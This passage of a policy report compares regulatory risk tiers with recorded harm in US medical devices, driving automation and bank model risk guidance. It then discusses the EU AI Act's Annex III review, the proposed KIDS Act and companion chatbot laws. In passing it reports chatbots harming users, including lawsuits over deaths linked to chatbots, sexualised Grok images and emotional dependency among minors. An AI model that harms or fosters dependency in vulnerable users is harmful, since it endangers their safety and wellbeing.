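In medicine and road transport, US regulators require companies to report certain kinds of harm, so the records depend less on what journalists notice. Regulators and companies can also count the devices, miles driven or models in use, while the AI incident databases have no such counts. But the tiers in these sectors are poor guides to recorded harm. Almost all AI-enabled medical devices are in the same tier. The levels of driving automation describe who is driving, not how dangerous the car is. Banks do not have to publish their models' failures, so outsiders cannot check their risk rankings.

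### How intended use sets a medical device's class

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices in class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) or class III (high risk), based largely on their intended use. Two programs could use the same model, one to measure a mole in a photograph and the other to classify the mole as cancerous or benign for a doctor. A wrong classification could delay treatment, so the second program is likely to face a stricter review.

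A device's class usually determines how it reaches the market. Most class II devices use the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This does not always require clinical testing. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, the strictest pathway. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use a third pathway, called de novo.

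*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list in August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. A group's concentration is its share of the recalled devices divided by its share of all devices, the same measure as for the EU AI Act's strict tiers.

| Group | Devices | Recalled | Concentration |
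|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) pathway | 877 | 42 | 1.0 |
| De novo pathway | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Premarket approval | 2 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Implanted devices | 6 | 2 | 7.0 |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 | 2.5 |
| Software alone | 664 | 14 | 0.4 |

The 510(k) devices account for 97.7% of recalled devices, but they make up 97.1% of all devices. Their concentration could not exceed 1.03 even if every recalled device were among them. Because the 510(k) group includes nearly every device, it cannot separate dangerous devices from safe ones. The high figures for premarket approval and implants come from one and two recalls respectively, so they may be due to chance.

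The FDA numbers recall classes and device classes in opposite directions, so a class I recall is the most serious kind, while a class I device is the least risky. Windecker and colleagues seem to confuse the two scales when they describe class I devices as high-risk.

### Clinical evidence and recalls

A recall removes or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules. Many recalls fix a fault before it hurts anyone, so recalls are an indirect measure of harm.

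*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the proportion for 510(k) devices in general.

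Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for medical specialty, year of clearance and type of manufacturer. Since almost all the devices are in class II, clinical evidence shows differences in recall risk among them that their class does not.

The link between lacking a clinical study and being recalled is less certain than the raw recall rates imply. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one, but the gap shrank once the researchers accounted for other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall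 within a year without a clinical study (uncertainty range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). The two ranges largely overlap.

Hardware made a much larger difference. Devices that combined software with hardware had about 4.5 times the hazard of recall (the rate at which recalls occur over time). Some of those recalls probably had nothing to do with AI, because a scanner can also have a faulty part or a wrong label. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, attributed 75 of 162 recalls of AI devices (46%) to software causes. The figure for all 510(k) devices was 9%. Even a software fault may not involve the AI, because these products also contain a lot of ordinary code.

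Ren and colleagues also found that the hazard of recall was about 3.3 times as high for devices with reports of usage problems, such as people not using the software as the manufacturer expected. The uncertainty range just includes no effect. If the link is real, a class based on intended use can miss some of the risk, because the risk depends partly on how people actually use the device.

Publicly listed companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' data but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. A simpler explanation is that listed companies sell more units, so more users discover faults. The recall data do not include how often hospitals use each device, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

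### Faults in the adverse-event reports

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 days, or five if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

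*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Of the reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths.

A few products account for most of the reports. Two product types, a system that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose monitor with a smartphone app, account for 594 reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but that does not fit their breakdown, in which the four largest product types account for only 82%.

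The manufacturers of these products may just be more careful about reporting, and nobody knows how many times patients used each device, so the products aren't necessarily unusually dangerous. On the other hand, a heart-rate monitoring system had only two reports, but both concerned a failure to send emergency alerts, which could be fatal if it happened again.

The labels are unreliable too. In both cases recorded as deaths, the glucose monitor was not to blame, according to the reports. One case recorded as an injury involved a false negative on a heart test, which the manufacturer traced to a human analyst. None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, and 73% do not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

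Some AI errors would be missing even from perfectly completed reports. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. The program greatly overestimates how common the disease is in the group, but no single prediction is clearly a malfunction, since some patients given an 80% chance should turn out to be healthy. A system that collects reports one patient at a time will probably miss this. The AI incident databases miss unfair scoring of job applicants for much the same reason.

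### Exemptions for wellness and decision support

In 2016 Congress decided that software is not a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with diagnosing or treating disease, as the FDA's *General Wellness* guidance explains. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its device rules against some other low-risk wellness products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains how a product's treatment depends on its intended use. The claims in this table are invented examples.

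| Claim for a low-risk app | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| It helps you relax | Not a medical device |
| It helps you relax, which may help you live well with high blood pressure | The FDA does not enforce the device rules |
| It treats an anxiety disorder | Medical device |

The FDA widened these exemptions on 6 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it will no longer focus its oversight on wellness products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or blood oxygen and meet certain criteria. It will also ease enforcement for some decision-support software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*, reports that the two changes limit the types of products the agency oversees.

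The FDA made the changes without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls that unusual for revisions of this size, and adds that neither guidance document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented both as a way to promote AI innovation.

There are good reasons for these exemptions. A step counter doesn't need a clinical trial, and a doctor can reject a recommendation from software. But the duty to report harm applies only to medical devices, so the maker of an exempt app doesn't have to tell the FDA if the app gives someone a falsely reassuring blood-pressure reading. An exemption therefore removes both the safety duties and the evidence that might show whether it was a mistake.

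### Health chatbots outside the device classes

ECRI, a US nonprofit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its 2026 list of health technology hazards. Its *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* names ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, and notes that such tools are not regulated as medical devices. Healthcare Dive reports that chatbot misuse ranked above the sudden loss of electronic systems and the sale of substandard or falsified medical products. AI risks also topped the 2025 list, and poor governance of medical AI came fifth in 2024.

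Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* describes a chatbot that wrongly approved a placement that would have put a patient at risk of burns. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* reports that ECRI deliberately tested general chatbots and left out products designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health. The top hazard on ECRI's list is therefore a product that its makers do not sell as a medical device.

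The ranking is an expert judgement rather than a count of injuries. ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* explains that ECRI draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests of devices. ECRI put chatbots first because it wants hospitals to pay attention to them, and their position does not mean that they have hurt more patients than anything else on the list. The lawsuits over chatbot deaths show that the concern is serious, but they do not provide a rate of harm either.

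The FDA has begun to consider how to regulate generative AI in medicine. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that ranks a software function by what it does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how bad the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. A tool that summarises a patient's notes would usually rank below one that changes a drug dose by itself.

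Neither factor depends directly on how a company advertises its product, so the method could rank a general chatbot realistically. But the FDA would apply it only to medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not explain which generative functions count as devices. It is also unclear how the ranking relates to the three existing device classes.

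The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the general-purpose model inside it. Model developers could voluntarily give the agency information for device makers to cite in their applications. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page says the paper is neither draft guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

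MedTech Dive reports that no medical device currently on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In its article on the discussion paper's release, it made the weaker claim that most of the more than 1,000 authorised AI devices do not include generative AI. Either way, most of the harm that generative AI does to patients is likely to happen outside the device classes, where manufacturers have no duty to report it.

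### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation based on how the manufacturer designed the system and what it expects the driver to do.

| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The driver, with help on either steering or speed at most |
| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise |
| 3 | The car drives in some conditions, but the driver must take over on request |
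| 4 | The car drives itself in some places or conditions |
| 5 | The car drives itself everywhere |

US regulators call Level 2 a "driver assistance system" and Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving systems". Lawmakers often attach stricter rules to the higher levels, although the levels don't rank danger. California, for example, requires permits for automated driving systems but not for Level 2. In the EU, vehicle law sets the requirements even for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

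A car that can drive for an hour without help is still classed as Level 2 if its manufacturer tells the driver to supervise throughout. The driver then remains responsible, even if they have stopped paying attention. The manufacturer's description affects which rules apply to a car, much as it does for chatbots.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports for both kinds of system since June 2021. The requirement applies to manufacturers and operators that the agency has identified (NHTSA, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) wrote in a 2026 letter to NHTSA that this is the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

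A company must report a crash involving either kind of system if somebody dies or goes to hospital, and must also report some other serious crashes, according to a federal notice by NHTSA. For automated driving systems, the order also covers less severe crashes. NHTSA no longer requires several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information, and companies with no crashes no longer have to file a monthly report confirming this.

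### Why raw crash counts mislead

In June 2022, NHTSA released its first data on crashes involving Level 2 systems and automated driving systems. The data covered about ten months and included 392 crashes with Level 2 systems, six of them fatal, and 130 with automated driving systems, none of them fatal. These counts don't by themselves show that Level 2 is more dangerous, because far more people were driving Level 2 cars.

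The order's data do not include miles driven, so the mileage below is invented.

| | Level 2 | Automated driving systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 392 | 130 |
| Miles driven (invented) | 2 billion | 10 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.2 | 13 |

With these distances, automated driving systems crash about 65 times as often per mile as Level 2 systems. This comparison is also unfair, because companies have to report minor crashes for automated systems but not for Level 2. Nobody was hurt in 108 of the 130 crashes with automated systems. The two kinds of system may also run on different roads. Robotaxis drive in city traffic, while many drivers use Level 2 mainly on motorways, where collisions are less frequent but happen at higher speeds.

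The absence of deaths among automated systems proves little over such a short distance. If a system has a true rate of $r$ deaths per mile, the probability of no deaths in $M$ miles is about

$$P(0) = e^{-rM}$$

US traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. A system exactly as dangerous as average traffic would therefore have an 89% chance of driving 10 million miles without a death. It would have to drive about 250 million miles before that chance fell to 5%. Over shorter distances, a record with no deaths is weak evidence that a system is safer than average traffic.

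The number of reported crashes also depends on what the car can record. NHTSA warns in a summary of the reports that many Level 2 vehicles have limited ability to record whether the system was on and how a crash happened. A manufacturer whose cars send crash data automatically will learn of more crashes, so it may look more dangerous than a competitor that finds out only when a customer complains. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, argues on its page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that the lack of recording rules limits the usefulness of the Level 2 database.

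A later count by Espeland (2026), an NHTSA analyst, covers only the higher levels of automation. Espeland reports 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system was on during the 30 seconds before the crash, and states that the figures are descriptive and support no claims about safety. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, uses the same crashes to study what the vehicles were doing beforehand.

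That caution fits the purpose of the order, which according to NHTSA is to help the agency identify possible safety defects. A cluster of similar crashes can justify an investigation without any mileage data. Comparing the danger of different automation levels requires miles driven, equal reporting thresholds and similar roads, and the order provides none of these.

### How banks rank their models

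In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same guidance. The OCC addressed its bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to national banks and federal savings associations.

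The guidance has no fixed tiers. Each bank judges a model's "materiality" from its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure by the size of the loan portfolio that depends on it. Models whose purpose is to help the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank higher.

The bank also considers each model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. If the bank decides a model is immaterial, it may only have to list it and watch for changes that could make it material. A highly material model needs thorough testing and independent experts who can challenge it. The models below are invented.

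| Model | Exposure | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts losses on $40 billion of mortgages | Very large | High materiality |
| Scores applicants for $20 million of small loans | Small | Possibly low materiality |
| Chooses which customers get a marketing email | Small | Low materiality |
| Generative chatbot that answers customers' questions | Any | Outside the guidance |

The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples mainly concern the bank, such as financial losses and errors in its accounts. A model that unfairly rejects people for small loans could harm them while costing the bank very little. Under the EU AI Act, software that rates individuals' creditworthiness is normally high-risk, however small the loans. US discrimination law still applies to the bank, but it does not determine how the bank ranks the model.

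The regulators also withdrew several related documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Credit-scoring models can still fall under the new guidance if they meet its definition of a model.

Materiality has an advantage over the AI Act's tiers because a bank can rank a model by how its staff use it. The Federal Reserve warns that even an accurate model can carry high risk if misused, and recommends further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new purpose. A bank can do this fairly easily because it is the deployer, whereas the provider of a general chatbot has much less information about how each customer uses it.

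The guidance sets no enforceable standards, although its language suggests that it does. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance covers other AI models but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duty to manage risk still applies to generative tools, and that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic models. Until the regulators issue something more specific, each bank has to choose its own controls for these tools.

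### The missing public record in banking

There appears to be no public record of harm from bank models to compare with their materiality. The guidance does not require banks to report failed models publicly, so it produces no equivalent of the FDA's database or NHTSA's crash reports.

Banks probably have much of the information needed to check whether their tiers match recorded harm. They commonly keep an inventory of their models, and the guidance encourages them to compare each model's predictions with what happened. A large bank could therefore calculate whether its high-materiality models fail more often or cause larger losses. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the inventory or records of the failures.

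General incident databases are a poor substitute because a customer who is refused a loan may not know whether a model made the decision, let alone how the bank ranked that model's risk.

### Where the three sectors differ

| | Medicine | Road transport | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the tier | Intended use and risk | Division of work between car and driver | Exposure and purpose |
| Required reports of harm | For medical devices | For Levels 2 to 5 | None under the guidance |
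| What outsiders can count | Devices, but not how often people use them | Crashes, but not miles from the same source | Neither models nor failures |
| Does the tier predict recorded harm? | Barely, as almost all AI devices share a class | Unknown without comparable rates | Impossible to test |
| Main products left out | Wellness apps and general chatbots | Levels 0 and 1 | Generative and agentic AI |

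Medicine has the gap most like the one in the EU AI Act. Two products can answer the same question about a patient's symptoms, but only the one whose maker claims a medical purpose must meet the device rules. ECRI's ranking suggests the other product may be the larger hazard, but the FDA's records can't confirm this because they include reports only on medical devices.

In banking, the exclusion depends on the technology. The guidance does not cover a generative chatbot, even if the bank openly uses it for an important decision, but it covers an older statistical model with the same purpose. Stating the purpose more clearly would therefore not bring the chatbot under the guidance.

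Road transport is the exception because the crash-reporting order covers Level 2 driver assistance, even though the driver remains responsible. The first data release included six fatal crashes, all involving Level 2 systems. If NHTSA had required reports only for automated driving systems, that release would have contained no deaths, and the lighter treatment of driver assistance would have looked safer than it was.

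## Should tiers follow recorded harm, and how can they be changed?

The EU AI Act already allows recorded harm to change its high-risk list, within limits. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add, modify or remove uses in Annex III by a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. The Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), COM(2026) 234, sets out two conditions for adding a use. The use must belong to one of the eight areas that Annex III already covers, and it must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The criteria in Article 7(2) for judging that risk include a system's intended purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, and the current and potential extent of harm.

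To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

Companionship and general conversation fall outside the eight areas, so the Commission can't add them under Article 7, however much harm they do. Lawmakers would have to create a new area, and a new prohibition would also need legislation. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the areas by 2 August 2028, and the listed uses and the prohibitions every year.

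The Commission has a lot of discretion when it compares risks. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that no official document, from the 2021 impact assessment to the recent guidelines, contains a specific method for calculating risks.

### The case for following the record

The duties exist to prevent harm, so they should apply where people get hurt. The Commission first drafted Annex III in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the list is partly a forecast. The incident record is the best available check on it.

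Evidence of harm also makes the duties easier to justify to the companies that pay for them. The maker of a recruitment tool can reasonably ask why it needs a risk-management system when the maker of a chatbot linked to a teenager's death does not.

Lawmakers can respond quickly. The EU enacted its ban on sexual deepfake systems about six months after Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images on X.

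### The case against

Incident records are least complete for the kinds of harm that much of Annex III addresses. When a scoring system unfairly rejects an applicant, the applicant and journalists seldom find out. Discrimination also violates a right even if nobody can measure the victim's loss, so a count of injuries would miss part of what Annex III is meant to protect.

Tiers based on recorded harm can also miss rare disasters. Suppose an AI system that controls a power grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that would kill 500 people, while a popular chatbot causes one death a year. Multiplying probability by severity gives the grid system an expected toll of half a death a year, so it ranks below the chatbot. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* argues that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would rank the grid system higher. The incident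 record would justify duties for the grid system only after a failure had killed 500 people, and there is a 99% chance that the system would run for ten years without one.

A list that followed the record closely would also be unstable. Suppose a use becomes high-risk in any year with at least five recorded incidents, and that incidents occur independently at a steady average rate. The number $X$ in a year then follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$:

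$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}$$

| Average incidents a year ($\lambda$) | Correct class under the rule | Chance of the wrong class, judged on one year | Chance of the wrong class, judged on three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lower tiers | 18% | 4% |
| 6 | High-risk | 29% | 21% |

The last column applies a threshold of 15 incidents over three years. A longer period reduces the errors, but the list then changes more slowly. Companies would find either version hard to plan for, since building the documentation and testing that the high-risk class requires can take more than a year. News coverage would make things worse, because a scandal prompts journalists to look for similar cases.

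These objections are much stronger against removing uses than against adding them. A series of well-documented incidents shows that a use can do serious harm, but a lack of incidents is only weak evidence that it is safe, because the harm may be hidden or may not have happened yet. The Commission could therefore add uses based on recorded harm and keep others on the list for other reasons even if they have clean records, with the drawback that the list would mostly grow.

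### What the Commission's first review found

The Commission published COM(2026) 234 on 20 May 2026 as its first yearly review under Article 112(1). The review drew on the views of member states, a public consultation and an incident database.

Most member states at the meeting saw no need to change the prohibitions, and many saw no need to change Annex III. They mainly argued that it was too early to judge because the high-risk duties did not apply yet.

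The consultation, held in June and July 2025, received 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations. Just over 10% of respondents proposed new prohibitions, and around 20% proposed additions to Annex III. The Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as satisfied with the lists, so the "substantial number" it said found Annex III adequate includes people who gave no opinion.

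The Commission took its incident data mainly from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which held 3,791 entries for January 2024 to May 2025. The report gives only rough shares, so the numbers in this table are approximate.

| How the Commission sorted the entries | Share | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half | Under 1,900 |
| Products under Annex I, mostly medical devices and self-driving vehicles | 10% | 380 |
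| Possibly relevant to the prohibitions | 20% | 760 |
| Within one of the eight areas of Annex III | 10% | 380 |
| Transparency duties only, or hypothetical risks | The rest | At least 380 |

On these figures, coverage is at most about 40%. It must in fact be lower, because the Commission found a "considerable number" of entries in both the prohibition group and the Annex III group that no current rule clearly covers. This is consistent with the 31% in the MIT tracker, which uses a different database. Leaving out the first group would raise the limit to about 80%, but that group combines military uses, which the Act exempts, with privacy and copyright disputes over systems that the Act may well cover.

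The sorting also limited what the review could find, because the Commission examined only the prohibition group and the Annex III group in detail. It could examine an incident outside the eight areas in detail only as a possible prohibited practice, not as a candidate for the high-risk class.

Within these limits, the Commission identified several gaps. It concluded that the existing prohibitions did not cover sexual deepfakes, because the systems that make them do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. Fraud tools might already be prohibited if the financial loss is significant and the AI plausibly caused it. Many incidents involved political disinformation, which falls within the area of democratic processes but does not clearly match any of the listed uses. The Commission left it to its guidelines to clarify whether disinformation falls under one of them.

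The assessment proposed no amendment to Annex III and marked several uses for monitoring. Its incident data were almost a year old by then and ended before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and the Grok images appeared. The next assessment is due in 2026.

### Why therapy chatbots stayed off the list

One member state asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should be high-risk when they are not medical devices. Companions and mental-support chatbots also came up repeatedly in the consultation. The European Commission gave four reasons for leaving the list alone:

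- Chatbots that meet the definition of a medical device already have to follow device law.
- The most harmful of the others may already be prohibited as manipulative or exploitative.
- Most of the rest fit none of the uses in Annex III, although those that recognise emotions do.
- The duty to disclose that the user is talking to a machine may reduce some of the risk.

Device law helps only if the company claims a medical purpose. The prohibitions in Article 5 are a weak safeguard too. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a study by the European consumer organisation BEUC with a Sciences Po law clinic, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, and found that uncertainty about what counts as manipulation limits how far Article 5 applies to companions. Disclosure rules may not help much either, since the users in the best-known cases probably knew they were talking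 to a machine.

Companionship's absence from Annex III is not a reason against adding it, because any new entry would be absent before it was added. The better objection is that companionship lies outside the annex's eight areas, which this review did not cover.

Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, calls these chatbots the product the Commission "couldn't classify". In *The Commission reviewed its AI list* (2026), he says they have caused documented deaths in Europe. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, since no court has tested the Belgian case. But Article 7 doesn't require proof that a product caused a death, and the Commission can also consider potential harm, so uncertainty about causation isn't enough to justify waiting.

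### Would official data reveal harm in the lower tiers?

The Commission plans to watch these chatbots closely, especially once the high-risk provisions start to apply. But those provisions will produce little evidence about these chatbots. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, but providers of therapy chatbots outside that class don't have to. Providers of systemic-risk models must also report them, which covers some chatbots but not those built on smaller models.

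The invented example of 50 incidents shows how misleading the official data could be. Strict-tier systems accounted for 15 incidents and lower-tier systems for 35. Suppose authorities receive reports of 12 of the strict-tier incidents and only 3 of the lower-tier ones, which are reported because they involved systemic-risk models. Coverage, the share of incidents involving strict-tier systems, would be 80% in the official data (12 of 15 reports), although the true figure is 30% (15 of 50 incidents). An official who relied on the reports would conclude that the tiers fit well.

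The Commission rejected a suggestion about AI for independent learning partly because it had found no incidents involving such systems. Finding none is weak evidence of safety if nobody has to report incidents for that kind of product. The decision may still be right, since the systems may be quite safe.

Press-based databases partly correct for this, and the Commission intends to keep collecting evidence with national authorities. A more direct remedy would be to collect safety data from widely used products in every tier. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from a US privacy group, would make companies publish key safety metrics for their chatbots. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) also recommends transparency duties to build evidence, and suggests that legislatures review the effects of chatbot laws after passing them. Legislatures could take either step without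 first classifying chatbots as high-risk.

### A new entry for companion chatbots

Lawmakers could add companionship and emotional support as an area in Annex III. Providers of companion apps, including Character.AI and Chai, would have to meet all the high-risk duties. The new area would not cover ChatGPT, which Raine began using for homework, unless it counted as high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines on general-purpose systems.

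As with other use-based tiers, a company could also avoid it by calling its companion a "creative writing partner" and changing little else. The burden would be heavy for small apps, because the high-risk duties were designed for systems that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan.

### The proposed EU KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, whose rules depend on who uses a product. According to the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* page, the law is meant to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. For social media it would set tiers by age: generally no accounts for children under 13, supervised accounts at 13 and 14, and independent accounts from 15.

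AI companions and general chatbots have no minimum age. Instead, Article 14 imposes duties on providers whose chatbots are accessible to minors, as Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* Providers must:

- avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- by default, not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it
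- assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small companies are exempt from the monitoring

Parents would also get tools to control access. According to Galissaire (2026) in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, the duties would apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18. Providers would therefore have to check users' ages or treat everyone as a minor, which would also protect adults whose ages they haven't checked. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce these duties.

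The proposal applies the same duties to an AI companion and a homework assistant, which avoids the main weakness of Annex III. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports this choice and argues that existing EU law does not adequately address emotional dependency or harmful answers in a crisis.

Survey evidence suggests that children pay little attention to the distinction between the two products. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. In the same age group, 40% used general-purpose tools at least weekly, whereas the figure based on parents' answers was 26%. This gap is a problem for a law that relies on parents to control access, and 42% of parents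 said they had no support in helping their children with generative AI.

The test for dependency will be hard to apply. One message saying that the bot missed the child seems harmless, but a hundred may not be. Roeingh points out that a chatbot's memory can protect a child as well as make them dependent on it. A chatbot that forgets last night's talk of suicide may misread today's conversation. The safety exception allows for such memories, but the provider has to decide which ones count as safety information.

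Industry views on EU rules are mixed. In *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, OpenAI favours targeted, harmonised EU rules that do not limit access to useful tools. An industry insider warns in Euronews' *Could the EU Kids Act unwittingly widen the transatlantic AI divide?* (2026) that more digital rules could make it harder for small European developers to compete. The US Senate is considering a stricter approach in the GUARD Act, which, as amended, would require age checks for all chatbot users and bar minors from AI companions, according to the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions*.

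### Companion chatbot laws in US states

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" (quoted in the ABA Journal). The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that this definition depends on what a system can do rather than its intended purpose, so it covers many general-purpose models.

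The law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, according to *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026). Operators must also provide safeguards for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The law excludes customer-service bots, video game features and common voice assistants.

New York's law defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* says that the definition also covers chatbots that merely act as companions. But the law exempts "productivity tools", and a company could argue that its general assistant is one. A product's intended purpose could then again decide whether the law applies.

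Critics of these laws prefer narrower ones. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) praises a Utah law that requires regular testing of mental health chatbots and oversight by licensed professionals. It objects to a North Carolina bill that would give platforms a "duty of loyalty" to their users. Utah's law gives companies clear tasks, but a law about mental health chatbots would probably not cover a teenager who confides in a homework assistant.

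Rules can also change a product before anyone enforces them. Character.AI began removing open-ended chats for US minors in November 2025, before California's law took effect, though the company was also facing lawsuits.

### Duties that depend on the number of users

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the Commission designates a service as very large, the company must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors. It cannot avoid these duties by describing its product differently.

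Basing duties on size suits a product that rarely harms any one user but has a billion of them. In the invented example of 1,000 systems, three general chatbots accounted for 20 incidents. Size-based duties would add only those three systems and cover 6.7 incidents per system, compared with 0.15 for the strict tiers. The companies involved can also afford the work.

Lawmakers wrote the Digital Services Act for other kinds of service. MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* reports that the Act has so far left chatbots in a regulatory grey area. CCDH (2026), the nonprofit that estimated the number of sexualised Grok images, wants the Commission to designate large standalone chatbots as search engines for now, and to give chatbots their own category when it reviews the law in 2027.

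Rules based on size would miss small apps, which are not necessarily safer. Chai is far less popular than ChatGPT, and a company with few users may also have few safety staff. Size-based rules therefore work best alongside rules that apply to dangerous products of any size.

### Scores built from incident data

A regulator could also replace the tiers with a numerical score. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) argue that the EU's categories are too broad to show, for instance, whether a chatbot's false answers are more dangerous than a recommendation system's declining accuracy. They sorted the failures in more than 1,200 documented incidents into 29 groups of technical vulnerabilities.

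Their score multiplies likelihood by impact and gives extra weight to severe outcomes. They then adjust it for the setting, the relevant regulations, the system's technical exposure and the risk that remains after safeguards. Finally, a simulation estimates how much the result could vary.

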